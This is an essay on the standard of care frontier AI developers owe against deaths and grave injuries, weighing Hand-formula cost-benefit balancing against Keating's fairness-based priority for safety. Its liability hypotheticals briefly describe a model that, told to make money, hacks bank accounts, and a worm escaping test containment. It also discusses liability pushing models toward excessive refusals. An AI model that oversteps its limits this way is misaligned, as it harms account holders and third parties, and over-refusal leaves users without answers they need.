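# How much precaution frontier AI developers owe against severe, irreversible harm: cost-benefit balancing and qualitative weighting

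## The choice between balancing costs and giving safety priority

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. These models answer medical questions, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision, and in doing so they can contribute to injuries and deaths. A developer can almost always make such harm less likely by adding a safeguard, delaying a release or withholding a model altogether. Each of these steps has a cost, and every developer stops adding precautions at some point, so someone has to judge whether it stopped too soon.

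One view is that a developer should keep spending on precautions until the next dollar prevents less than a dollar's worth of harm. Another is that a dollar saved does not fully offset a dollar's worth of death or crippling injury, so the developer owes the people it endangers more precaution than that calculation suggests. The dispute predates AI and comes from accident law, where lawyers and economists have debated it in relation to cars and workplaces.

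### What a developer gives up

Frontier developers made several such decisions in 2026. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its own security and the model's alignment, meaning how closely the model's behavior matches what people intend. No particular incident prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In September, OpenAI had halted the rollout of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

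Withholding a finished model can set a developer back more than starting the next one late. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public because the model was skilled at hacking. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post hostile to the company, quotes Amodei as saying that holding Mythos back from February to June probably used up "a significant chunk" of a several-month lead.

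A full account of a precaution's costs includes the benefits that users lose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes from a developer's perspective that not building AI deprives people of benefits such as cures for disease, while building it too fast is reckless. The same tension arises in small design choices. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan imagines a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer had to pay whenever someone used the answer for self-harm, it would have reason to make the model refuse far more often than is desirable, and people with ordinary questions would go without an answer.

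### Precaution, standard of care and expected value

Precaution here means anything a developer does, or refrains from doing, to make a harm less likely or less severe. Ramakrishnan describes several precautions for a chatbot that might push vulnerable people toward suicide. Before release, the developer can test how often the model encourages self-harm and retrain it to do so less. After release, the developer can monitor conversations, direct users in distress to mental health services, or suspend their accounts. The measures after release require the developer to keep the model on servers it controls. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), anyone can copy and alter them, and the developer can no longer monitor or correct what the model does. The way a developer releases a model is therefore also a precaution. One option between full publication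 and none is to give a powerful model first to the people who defend critical computer systems and only later to everyone else.

A standard of care is the level of precaution a person or company must take to meet its duty. Lawyers usually approach it by looking at a specific omission. CALI's torts casebook *Negligence* advises students to look for a precaution that the defendant could have taken but did not, though omitting it may have been reasonable. Pandya (2025), in *The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care*, divides the lawyer's task into identifying the standard that applies and working out what could prove that omitting a given precaution violated it. The dispute over whether to balance costs or give safety priority is about the standard itself, so two people can agree on every fact about a safeguard, including its price and the number of injuries it would prevent, and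 still disagree about whether the developer had to install it.

The balancing approach is based on expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a software flaw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $50 million of damage in a given year and otherwise causes none. The expected loss is $50,000 a year. A repair that halves the chance reduces the expected loss by $25,000 a year, although in most years the flaw would have caused no damage even without the repair.

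Cost-justified precaution is precaution taken up to the point where one more dollar spent prevents less than one dollar of expected harm. On this measure, the developer should make the repair if it costs $20,000 a year and may skip it at $30,000. The comparison applies to each additional step separately. A safety program that costs $1 million and prevents $5 million of expected harm is worth its cost overall, but its last $100,000 may prevent only $40,000 of harm, and a developer that balances costs may cut that part. To run the same comparison for deaths, analysts need a dollar figure for preventing one death. They commonly use the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people pay or accept for small changes in their own risk of dying.

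### Four possible standards

Dollar balancing requires only cost-justified precautions. Its best-known legal form is the Hand formula. As Weil states it in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, a defendant is at fault for omitting a precaution less burdensome than the expected harm it would have prevented. A standard that gives safety extra weight still compares cost and benefit, but it requires some precautions that cost more than their dollar benefit. Feasible precaution requires every precaution that is technically possible and would not cripple the activity. The safe level is the point at which no significant risk of severe harm remains, and it is set without regard to cost.

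Extra weight, feasible precaution and the safe level are all forms of qualitative weighting, which means giving grave harm more weight than its dollar value because of the kind of harm it is. They differ in when cost excuses a developer from taking a precaution. Under a standard of extra weight, a high enough cost is an excuse. Under the feasible standard, cost is an excuse only if it would end the activity, and under the safe level it is never an excuse. The legal scholar Keating (2003), in *Pressing Precaution Beyond the Point of Cost-Justification*, drew the feasible and safe standards from American federal statutes.

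Economists object to giving safety priority because, past the cost-justified point, extra safety is worth less than it costs, and society would be better off spending the money elsewhere. Keating answers that this reasoning treats every human interest, from physical integrity to the enjoyment of fine wine, as exchangeable at some rate. Because a company can compensate the owner of a wrecked car but not someone it has killed, it has to treat the people it might kill fairly when it creates the risk. This argument covers only severe irreversible harm, meaning death or an injury so grave that neither treatment nor money can restore the victim's life to what it was. For lesser injuries, where compensation works, it gives no reason to go beyond balancing.

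### Who sets the standard

Courts, legislatures, regulators and developers all help set the standard. In the United States, courts set the default through the law of negligence, a part of tort law, under which injured people sue those who harmed them. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people's bodies or property. This duty applies to AI companies without new legislation, and a developer owes it to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, including people who never accepted its terms of service or used its product.

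van der Merwe and colleagues give three cases in which a developer might plausibly be liable under this law:

- During testing, researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, and the worm escapes through a hole in the company's containment and damages millions of machines.
- A user tells a released model to make money, and the model hacks into bank accounts.
- A company releases a model without checking how criminals might misuse it, and one of them builds a worm with its help.

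The injured parties would have to show in each case that the company failed to take reasonable care.

Other kinds of liability may also apply, but less certainly than negligence. Strict liability requires a party to pay for harm it causes even if it took all required care. Courts impose it on a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and are reluctant to add others. Some courts may also come to treat AI models as products, which would subject developers to products liability, some of which is strict. Ramakrishnan found that no state court had clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service, and concluded that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. The duty of care in negligence is broadest for death and bodily injury and narrow for economic loss and emotional distress.

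The default still leaves the main question open. Courts ask what a reasonable person would have done under the circumstances, and juries answer case by case. Keating observes that their verdicts don't make the general idea of reasonableness any more precise. An influential school of economists and judges takes "reasonable" to mean "cost-justified", but Keating denies that the two are the same. There is also little precedent on AI. In 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the common law carry weight with judges, announced a project to draft principles on physical harm from AI, to guide courts where no legislation applies. Its *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* reports that the law professor leading the project said at the time that there were not yet enough decided cases to summarize. People are now bringing cases, including the suits over deaths linked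 to chatbots that Business Standard's *When AI chatbots become advisors, who is responsible when things go wrong?* describes.

Legislatures can replace the default or build on it. In 2025, California and New York passed laws that require frontier developers to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents. In its findings, the California legislature said that safety will depend partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", a phrase compatible with any of the four standards. Where legislatures have created regulators, those regulators can go further and prescribe particular tests or require a license.

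Such rules also shape what courts do. If a company breaks a statute meant to prevent the very harm that occurred, judges often treat the violation as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence, according to van der Merwe and colleagues. Compliance protects a company less than violation hurts it, because courts typically treat following regulations as necessary but not sufficient to show due care. A legislature may make compliance a full defense, but Amodei has argued against this. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the November essay proposed that a company which follows AI rules should still answer for harm it causes through lack of due care.

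Developers set standards for themselves whenever they decide that a model is ready, and their common practices can come to shape what the law requires. Courts generally treat failure to follow an industry's safety customs as strong evidence of negligence, so once most developers voluntarily adopt a precaution, the rest take a legal risk by omitting it. The weakness of a self-imposed standard is that the company also judges whether it has met it. Tech Trenches makes this complaint about Anthropic's delay, noting that nobody outside the company saw the original training date and that Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough for training to begin. The complaint shows why an outside standard matters even for a developer that professes a strict one. It does not show that the delay was a sham, and Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did move something.

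### An invented example: the chatbot safeguard

In this hypothetical case, a developer runs a chatbot that contributes to a small number of deaths each year, all among users in acute crisis. The developer could add a safeguard that would prevent some, but not all, of these deaths.

| Fact | Figure |
|---|---|
| Users of the chatbot | 300 million |
| Users in acute crisis | 3 million |
| Deaths to which the chatbot contributes | 30 a year |
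| Deaths the safeguard would prevent | 6 a year |
| Cost of the safeguard | $120 million a year |
| Dollar value of one life | $14 million |
| Developer's revenue | $10 billion a year |

For a user in acute crisis, the risk of such a death is 1 in 100,000 a year. The average across all users is 1 in 10 million, though 297 million of them face no such risk. The safeguard would reduce deaths to 24 a year and the risk to a user in crisis to 1 in 125,000. It costs 40 cents per user per year, or 1.2 percent of the developer's revenue. The example treats all these figures as known, but nobody can tell in advance which six people the safeguard would save.

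## Deciding which harms call for more than ordinary care

A developer can't owe extra precaution against every harm its model might cause, including bad travel advice and wasted time. A rule that put preventing all such harms ahead of cost would make it impossible to release any model. *Irreparable Injury and Extraordinary Precaution* (Keating, 2003) applies the stricter standards only to severe, irreversible harm, and only when the risk is significant, because almost every activity carries some remote chance of killing someone. If the harm is minor or reparable, or the risk is insignificant, the developer owes only ordinary care.

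### Why fairness cannot wait for compensation

In *Vincent v. Lake Erie*, a 1910 Minnesota case, a ship stayed tied to another company's dock during a violent storm and damaged the dock. The court held that the shipowner could save the ship this way but had to pay for the damage. Keating, in *Irreparable Injury and the Limits of the Law of Torts*, accepts that balancing costs was right here. The ship and the dock both had a price, so it made sense to sacrifice the cheaper one. Who should bear the loss could be decided after the storm, because a payment would make the dock owner whole.

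If saving the ship had meant crushing a dockworker, no later payment could have compensated that person. Keating concludes that with grave injuries to people, "Fairness must be done ex ante", that is, when someone decides how much risk others will bear. An AI developer makes that decision when it releases a model or decides against a safeguard, and a later fund for bereaved families would not compensate the users who died.

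In his 2003 article, Keating treats a risk as fair in advance if the people exposed to it can expect to gain from the practice that creates it, and if nobody could improve their prospects without imposing a comparable hardship on others. This test permits some risk. Drivers endanger one another, but each gains the freedom to drive. City residents who will never haul gasoline still gain from the tanker trucks that pass their homes. The relevant comparison for a developer is between a chatbot with the safeguard and one without it, even though people in crisis may, as the developer might reply, benefit from chatbots too. In the invented example, the safeguard costs 40 cents per user per year, which is hardly a hardship comparable to death.

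### What damages for a death leave out

Tort law relies on the threat of damages to make people careful, but the damages for a death are incomplete. Under the old common law, a victim's claim died with the victim. In 1846, the British Parliament allowed dependent relatives to sue for the financial support they had lost, and American states copied the idea. After a negligent killing today, the victim's estate can usually recover what the victim could have claimed while alive, such as compensation for pain before death, and relatives can recover for their own losses. In the great majority of American states, nobody can recover the value of the life to the person who lost it. In a 2023 Jotwell review of Keating's essay, Leslie Kendrick observes that tort law does not even attempt redress for arguably the worst kinds of harm.

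Lawyers have an old saying that it is cheaper to kill a victim than to maim one. Keating cites New York City jury verdicts from 1984 to 1993, which averaged just over $1 million for wrongful deaths and over $3 million for victims left with lasting injuries. The threat of damages therefore gives the weakest incentive to prevent death, the harm people most want to avoid. Suppose a developer expects to pay $2 million for each death, while the value of a statistical life is $14 million. A safeguard that costs $5 million per life saved is cost-justified, but the threat of damages gives the developer no reason to install it.

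An economist can accept all of this and still favor balancing. Because of the gap in damages, a developer guided only by its likely legal bills will take less precaution than balancing requires, but it does not follow that the developer owes more than balancing requires. A legislature could close the gap by adding the value of the lost life to the award. Punitive damages would close it only in part, because courts mainly reserve them for serious wrongdoing, and a moment of ordinary carelessness can also kill. Keating prefers regulation that fixes the required precaution in advance, but a regulator could set it at the cost-justified level. The case for requiring more precaution than balancing does therefore rests on his argument about fairness.

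### Two meanings of "irreversible"

Discussions of AI risk often use "irreversible" to mean either a loss that no compensation can repair, such as a death, or a step that closes off later choices. Draper (2016) writes about the second in *Human Survival, Risk, and Law*, quoting a 1971 warning that pollution could reach a point where no feasible effort would counteract it.

Irreparable loss and the closing off of choices can each occur without the other. When a patient dies after following a chatbot's advice, nothing can repair the loss, but the developer can still correct the model. When a developer publishes a model's weights, it can never recall them, even if nobody is hurt. Severe irreversible harm involves irreparable loss, and only that kind of irreversibility supports Keating's argument about compensation. The closing off of choices supports a separate argument for keeping options open,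 which matters most when nobody can estimate the probability of harm.

### Property, model weights and the mind

Some property is as hard to replace as a limb. Keating concedes that a family whose home and possessions burn can buy another house but will build a different life in it. Kendrick asks where such losses fit in Keating's theory, along with damage to nature and the extinction of species. If irreparability were the only test, all of these losses would call for more than ordinary care. Keating distinguishes bodily injury by its effect on a person's ability to act, since a crippling injury makes it harder to pursue almost any aim a person might have.

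A trillion-dollar property loss falls outside the category despite its size, if it consists of things that money can replace. Some statutory definitions of catastrophe nevertheless list large property losses alongside mass death. The strongest reason to treat the trillion-dollar loss differently is that no developer could pay for it. The economist J. Gregory Sidak considers this problem in a lecture on business disputes. An American court will usually order a company to stop doing something only if the harm would otherwise be irreparable, and Sidak (2017), in *Is Harm Ever Irreparable?*, doubts that commercial harm often is. He distinguishes three things the word could mean:

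- Nobody can measure the harm with confidence. Sidak finds this increasingly implausible in business cases, given modern data and statistical methods.
- The harm exceeds what the defendant can pay. Sidak answers that the victim can become a creditor in bankruptcy, or even take control of the company.
- The harm destroys value instead of moving it from one party to another. Sidak accepts this as a legitimate ground for a court to step in.

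If a developer worth $100 billion causes a trillion dollars of damage, its victims can take over the company and still be $900 billion short. A company that cannot pay for the harm has too little incentive to prevent it, which is a good reason to require insurance or regulate in advance. But insurers or governments could still rebuild what the victims lost, so the loss is no reason to weigh property above its dollar value. Any deaths that followed, for instance because hospitals lost power, would count as severe irreversible harm in their own right. The distinction between property loss and irreversible harm breaks down at a large enough scale because, as Draper points out, insurance cannot compensate anyone for the collapse of civilization.

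Sidak's doubts are less convincing when the victim is a person. Economists can measure a dead worker's lost earnings and put a dollar figure on the death itself, but measuring a loss does not repair it. His method also depends on imagining the price the two sides would have agreed on. He recognizes that sometimes no such price exists, because the least the owner would accept is more than the other party would pay. Most people would not sell their lives at any price, so a court cannot use an imagined sale to value the loss.

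A defender of balancing can extend the challenge by pointing out that a developer exposes each user to a small chance of death rather than asking anyone to sell a life, and that people often accept such chances for money, as when they take riskier jobs for higher pay. Keating replies that accepting a risk for one's own purposes differs from having someone else impose it, and that when an activity is large enough, some deaths are certain and only the victims' identities are unknown. The chatbot in the example contributes to deaths every year, so its developer cannot treat death as a mere possibility. This reply is persuasive for people who never agreed to the risk. It is weaker for a user who understood the danger and chose to carry on, though someone in acute crisis is unlikely to have made such an informed choice.

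Stolen or openly released weights are a hard case for another reason. Losing control of a model removes options but does not in itself injure anyone. If the model could do no worse than write spam, releasing it would require only ordinary care, even though the release would be permanent. If it could give a criminal substantial help in killing people, the risk of those deaths could trigger the stricter duty. Permanence then increases the risk, because the developer can no longer suspend an account or patch the model after the first warning sign. The same reasoning applies to theft, where the precaution is security that the developer must have in place beforehand.

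Severe psychological injury can call for more than ordinary care. Keating's list of harms beyond full repair includes "much emotional trauma" alongside disfigurement and chronic disease, and he gives the example of a parent who has watched someone's negligence kill their child. As with bodily injury, the test should be whether treatment or money can restore the life the person had. A user's lasting, disabling mental illness would therefore qualify, but not a month of misery from which the user recovers. Negligence law imposes only a narrow duty regarding emotional distress, so a developer could have a strong moral reason for extra precaution even where a court would award nothing.

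### How large a risk must be

The leading American discussion of significant risk is the Supreme Court's 1980 Benzene decision. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the workplace air limit for benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukemia, from 10 parts per million to 1. It reasoned that no level of a carcinogen is known to be safe, so employers had to go as low as they feasibly could. The Court struck the rule down. Justice Stevens, writing for a plurality, held that OSHA first had to find that the existing limit left workers facing a significant risk. Workplaces contain thousands of known or suspected carcinogens, and without that finding OSHA could impose enormous costs for little discernible benefit.

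Stevens wrote that a one in a billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water "clearly could not be considered significant", but that a reasonable person might well see a significant risk in a one in a thousand chance of death from regularly inhaling gasoline vapors that are 2 percent benzene. He left OSHA to judge the risks in between and said that the requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket". OSHA did not have to calculate exact odds or reach scientific certainty, and it could err on the side of protection where reputable science supported it.

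The two examples make a poor benchmark because they use different units. One gives the risk of a single drink and the other the risk of repeated exposure, and neither is an annual figure. Someone who has eight drinks of water a day for 70 years has about 200,000 drinks. If each carries a one-in-a-billion risk, the lifetime risk is roughly 1 in 5,000, which no longer looks trivial.

A more useful comparison is an industry witness's estimate in the case that exposure at existing levels would cause at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers, or an annual risk of at most about 1 in 90,000 for each worker. The plurality expressed no opinion on whether a risk of that size would be significant.

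The Benzene decision interprets one workplace statute, and other laws work differently. In 1987, a court held that the Environmental Protection Agency could regulate drinking-water contaminants without first finding a significant risk (Environmental Law Reporter, 1987). The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act set a numerical goal of bringing the most exposed person's added lifetime cancer risk below one in a million. The Benzene decision is therefore an example for AI developers of how to reason about a threshold, and it does not bind anyone to a particular figure.

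### Whose risk to count

The chatbot's 30 deaths a year can produce very different odds, depending on the group over which an analyst spreads them.

| Risk | Odds of death | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all 300 million chatbot users | 1 in 10 million | One year |
| Chatbot users in acute crisis (3 million) | 1 in 100,000 | One year |
| Benzene workers, by the industry witness's estimate | 1 in 90,000 | One year |

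Suppose a regulator treats an annual risk above 1 in a million, the upper limit of the lowest British risk band, as significant. The average risk is a tenth of that threshold, while the risk to users in crisis is ten times the threshold. A developer that reports the average therefore owes ordinary care, and one that reports the risk to users in crisis owes something stricter, although the product and the deaths are the same. The result also depends on the period over which the limit applies. Under a lifetime limit of 1 in a million, the average user would reach the limit after ten years, and a user in crisis would reach it in about five weeks.

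The group in crisis is the better choice here. No one faces the average risk, since most users face none and those in crisis face a hundred times the average. A developer could also halve the average by signing up another 300 million people who are not in crisis, without preventing any deaths. American safety statutes guard against this kind of dilution. Under the clean air amendments, regulators consider the risk to the most exposed person, and the law on pesticide residues in food requires an extra margin of safety for infants and children.

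Dividing users into ever smaller groups would eventually make every fatal risk significant, because the risk among the 30 people who die was 100 percent. One sensible limit is to count only groups that the developer could recognize before the harm occurs. Users in crisis often reveal their state in what they write, so a developer can estimate their risk and act on it. It could not do this for users with a rare sensitivity that nobody can detect in advance.

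Even then, the numbers alone may not settle the matter, because Keating argues that a significant risk must also stand out from other risks. The annual risk of dying on American roads was about 1 in 6,000 when he wrote, far higher than anything in the chatbot example, and he notes that people tolerate it because an ordinary life without driving would be very hard. A developer might argue that an extra risk of 1 in 100,000 barely stands out for people in acute crisis, who already face grave danger from other causes. But Keating also asks whether a risk is unexpected and gratuitous. He argues that the danger of a gas tank explosion stands out more in a family car than on a motorcycle because families buy such cars expecting to keep their children safe. Someone who turns to a chatbot for help in a crisis has a similar expectation, and it is hard to call a risk a necessary part of using one if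 the developer could remove it for 40 cents per user.

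## Calculating the level of precaution that pays for itself

A developer that accepts dollar balancing can work out its duty in advance if it can estimate the risks and put a price on the harm. The method combines a formula from a 1947 case about a sunken barge with the dollar values that American agencies use for deaths and injuries.

### The barge case and the Hand formula

In January 1944, the barge *Anna C* was moored at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour. Two men from a tug adjusted its mooring lines carelessly, and it broke adrift and hit a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. Tugs with pumps could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore the evening before, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak, and it sank. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner had also been careless and should therefore bear part of the loss.

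In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, reasoned that a barge owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits the precautions is liable if B is less than P multiplied by L.

Hand put no numbers into his formula. He noted that the danger grows when a storm threatens or the harbor is crowded, and that an attendant must be free to go ashore at times. Given how busy the harbor was that winter, he held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours. The owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking. All the losses were to property, so Hand did not have to put a price on a life.

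His formula compares the whole burden of precaution with the whole risk, but a developer usually chooses among many levels of precaution. Economists therefore apply the formula to one step of added precaution at a time. Waisman (2014), in *Reasonable Precaution for the Individual*, traces this marginal reading to William Landes and Richard Posner. Here B is the added cost of the next step, and P is how much that step lowers the probability of harm. The developer owes the step if its added cost is smaller than the fall in probability multiplied by the size of the harm.

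### Four steps

A safety officer can apply the marginal version as follows:

1. List the possible precautions, including delay and a narrower release. Split large programs into parts that the developer could adopt separately.
2. Estimate how much each part would lower the risk, given the precautions already in place. Two filters that catch the same dangerous conversations are worth little more than one.
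3. Put a dollar figure on the harm, including deaths and injuries.
4. Starting with the best value for money, compare what each part adds to the cost with the expected loss it prevents. Stop when the next part costs more than it prevents.

The cost of each part includes the benefits that users and outsiders lose because of it.

### Pricing a death

The Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation* explains the value of a statistical life with an example. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay an average of $100 to lower their own risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and the group can expect one fewer death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. The people in the example are paying for a small reduction in risk, not putting a price on certain death, and the agency stresses that the figure is not what anyone would pay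 to save a particular person.

Economists estimate what people pay for safety by studying how much more workers earn in dangerous jobs and what buyers spend on smoke detectors or car safety options. They also run surveys. The EPA's long-standing figure came from 26 studies, 21 based on wages and five on surveys.

Current official values of a statistical life are close together. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The Department of Health and Human Services' *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives a central value of $14.1 million for deaths prevented in 2026, with low and high estimates of $6.6 million and $21.5 million. The EPA recommends $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which its analysts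 update to the year of the analysis.

Agencies price injuries on a similar scale, as the Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) does for transport safety. HHS analysts can use the value of a year in full health, which Kearsley puts at $726,000 if analysts discount future years at 3 percent. An injury that halves someone's quality of life for a year then counts as $363,000. At 7 percent, the value of a healthy year rises to about $1.2 million, because analysts divide the same value of a statistical life among fewer discounted years.

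These values leave out several things people care about. They mostly reflect what people would pay to protect themselves, although the EPA notes that people often pay more for a measure that protects others too. People may also pay more to avoid a death they especially dread, such as one from cancer. The totals also don't show who gains and who loses. A policy passes the test if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. Keating's objection applies here, since nobody can compensate the dead.

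### Three safety programs against a $200 billion harm

Ramakrishnan imagines a developer whose model has a 2 percent chance of causing $200 billion in damage. The developer can choose a basic, an advanced or a comprehensive safety program. Ramakrishnan devised the figures to show how liability affects a company too small to pay for the harm, but they also illustrate cost-benefit balancing well.

| Program | Total cost | Remaining risk | Expected loss | Added cost | Added loss prevented |
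|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | – | – |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $10 million | $2 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $40 million | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $150 million | $800 million |

The basic program prevents $200 of expected loss for every dollar it costs. Moving from basic to advanced prevents $25 of expected loss per added dollar, and moving from advanced to comprehensive prevents a little over $5. Each step prevents more expected loss than it costs, so the developer owes the comprehensive program.

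If the comprehensive program cost $1 billion instead, the last step would cost $950 million and prevent only $800 million of expected loss, so the developer could stop at the advanced program.

With the original prices, the last step is worth taking for any harm above $37.5 billion. Dollar balancing is therefore already demanding when the stakes are vast. At $14 million per life, a $200 billion harm is equivalent to about 14,000 deaths, and a developer could not use cost-benefit analysis to justify refusing to spend $150 million to make such a disaster five times less likely. Ramakrishnan thinks it plausible that, for gigantic risks, the total harm prevented and the total benefits provided matter far more than fairness between the parties to a lawsuit.

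Even so, balancing leaves some risk in place. After the comprehensive program, there is still a 1 in 1,000 chance of the disaster, with an expected loss of $200 million. A further program that removed this chance for $300 million would fail the test. Someone who gives safety priority could reasonably ask whether a company with billions in revenue should leave that chance in place to save $300 million.

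### Why the chatbot safeguard fails

The safeguard in the invented example would prevent six deaths a year. At $14 million per death prevented, its benefit is $84 million, which is $36 million less than its $120 million cost. The safeguard costs $20 million per life saved, so under dollar balancing the developer may leave it out.

If the developer could install the safeguard in parts, it might still owe some of them. Suppose one part cost $40 million and prevented four deaths, a benefit of $56 million, while the rest cost $80 million and prevented two deaths, a benefit of $28 million. Only the first part would pass the cost-benefit test. A developer that assesses its safeguards only as whole packages may wrongly conclude that a worthwhile precaution is too expensive.

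Whether the safeguard passes also depends on which official value the analyst uses. It fails with the low HHS estimate, which puts the benefit at about $40 million, and passes with the high one, which puts it at $129 million. An analyst who reports only the central figure hides that the result changes within the government's range.

Ford's calculations in the 1970s show how much a cost-benefit result can depend on the value placed on a life. As Waisman recounts, in a report that emerged in litigation over the Pinto, a small car, Ford considered an $11 device to prevent fuel tank fires. Fitting it to 12.5 million vehicles would have cost $137 million. Ford valued the benefit, preventing 180 deaths and 180 serious burns, at $49.5 million and concluded that the device was not worth its cost. But it valued each life at only $200,000. The device would have been worth its cost at any value above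 about $700,000, and today's official values are well above that even after allowing for inflation. Many people, including many jurors, see such calculations as callous in themselves, but this one also used a value that economists would now reject.

Valuing a life more highly would not satisfy every critic. Waisman imagines a city of five million people that could buy a $10 million safety net for workers building a bridge. The net would save one life, which the city values at $5 million, so it fails a cost-benefit test, although it would cost each resident only $2. If the city valued a life at $20 million, a $40 million net would still fail. Waisman objects to adding up costs that are trivial for each person who pays them, and this objection applies whatever value the city puts on a life.

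### The case for balancing in dollars

A defender of balancing can argue that the safeguard isn't worth its price even to the people it protects. It would lower a crisis user's annual risk by 1 in 500,000, which is worth $28 at $14 million per life. If only the three million users in crisis paid for it, each would pay $40, so a rule that forced them to buy it would leave them worse off. This argument is persuasive when the people at risk also bear the cost, but it is much weaker when the developer could spread the cost across 300 million users at 40 cents each.

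Another argument is that the same money might save more lives elsewhere. In the 1990s, Tammy Tengs and colleagues compared the costs of some 500 life-saving measures in the United States. Some saved money, while others cost billions of dollars per additional year of life. Tengs and John Graham then estimated that moving the same money to the most effective measures could save about twice as many lives. The prices are out of date, but the reasoning still applies to any safety team with a fixed budget. If the team could prevent deaths elsewhere for $5 million each, $120 million would save 24 people instead of six.

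But a developer that rejects the safeguard may use the money to buy more computing power or pay its shareholders rather than to save anyone. The argument is strong for a government agency or a safety team choosing among precautions, but weak for a company that keeps the savings. A regulator can test the company's sincerity by asking which precaution it will fund instead.

Using one published price for a life also makes decisions more consistent. Without it, a developer might spend $50 million per life saved on one product and refuse to spend $1 million per life saved on another, perhaps because the first had been in the news. A common published price lets outsiders check the developer's calculations too. In 2023, a federal appeals court vacated a Consumer Product Safety Commission rule on window coverings and criticized the number of arithmetic mistakes in the agency's analysis.

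The same commission found exceptions hard to justify. In 2024, it issued guidance that valued a child's life at about $26 million, twice the value for an adult. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026, explaining in the Federal Register (2026) that other agencies used a single value for all ages. It also said that the evidence for doubling came from only four surveys, some of them of parents in places such as Milan and Orlando, and that the value would have halved on a person's 18th birthday. The commission added that it could still give children special attention when choosing what to regulate, but should not hide that choice in the benefit figures.

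If a developer wants to give severe harm extra weight and quietly raises the value it assigns to a life until its preferred safeguard passes the cost-benefit test, it presents a moral judgment as a measurement. It would do better to report the ordinary calculation, then state how much more it is willing to pay and why.

Balancing also counts benefits to people other than the developer and its customers. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, lists AI's tendency to benefit outsiders among the few features that call for adjusting liability law. A developer earns nothing from many of these benefits, so it has too little reason to protect them when it decides what its model may do.

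Ramakrishnan's point about questions on medicine doses also applies to a chatbot that helps doctors with diagnosis. If the developer had to pay whenever a plausible but wrong diagnosis led to a death, it might withdraw the feature even though it helped many other patients. Similarly, publishing a model that is good at hacking may help some attackers but help defenders more. Ramakrishnan believes liability has probably already driven some useful vaccines off the market or reduced their supply.

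Ramakrishnan uses these examples to argue against strict liability, but they also count against any standard that considers only the harm a model does. If a safeguard prevented six suicides but made the chatbot so reluctant to discuss symptoms that seven people died of untreated illnesses, it would be a bad safeguard under any sensible standard. Someone who gives safety priority can accept this, because there are deaths on both sides. The disagreement is about whether benefits such as convenience and profit can outweigh a death if they are large enough, as dollar balancing allows.

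### Wealth, omitted harms and invented probabilities

Critics object that the value of a statistical life depends on wealth, since people can pay only what they can afford. Kearsley's figures rise in proportion to real earnings, which forecasters expect to grow by about 1.1 percent a year. If that growth continued and the safeguard's cost rose only with inflation, the safeguard would become cost-justified in the late 2050s because Americans would be richer, even though it would still save six people a year.

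U.S. agencies avoid the worst consequences by using one figure for everyone. The EPA, for example, applies the same value regardless of age or income. But a developer with users around the world has to choose whether to do the same. If it scaled the American value to local incomes, a death in a country with a tenth of American income would count for about $1.4 million, and the developer might owe a safeguard to Americans but not to people there.

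Economists can reply that poorer people would often rather spend their money on food or schooling than on a small reduction in risk. That is a good reason not to charge them for American levels of safety, but it does not justify giving them less protection when the developer pays. Using a single value for all users answers the objection, but the developer has to defend that value on moral grounds because it will not come from studies of what people pay to reduce risk.

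Another objection is that analysts tend to leave out harms they cannot easily price. According to The Regulatory Review's *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (2026), the EPA announced in January 2026 that it would stop putting dollar values on certain health effects of ozone and fine particles, citing uncertainty about the values. Those effects then counted as zero in its analysis of national air pollution standards, although zero was surely a worse estimate than the uncertain figures it replaced.

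Courts can make a similar mistake. In *McCarty v. Pheasant Run* (1987), Judge Posner applied the Hand formula and refused to hold a hotel liable after an intruder entered a guest's room through an unlocked door and assaulted her. In a 2020 paper also titled *McCarty v. Pheasant Run, Inc*, Brenner Johnson wrote a dissent from the decision, arguing that judges often misunderstand and undervalue the loss of personal autonomy in sexual violence.

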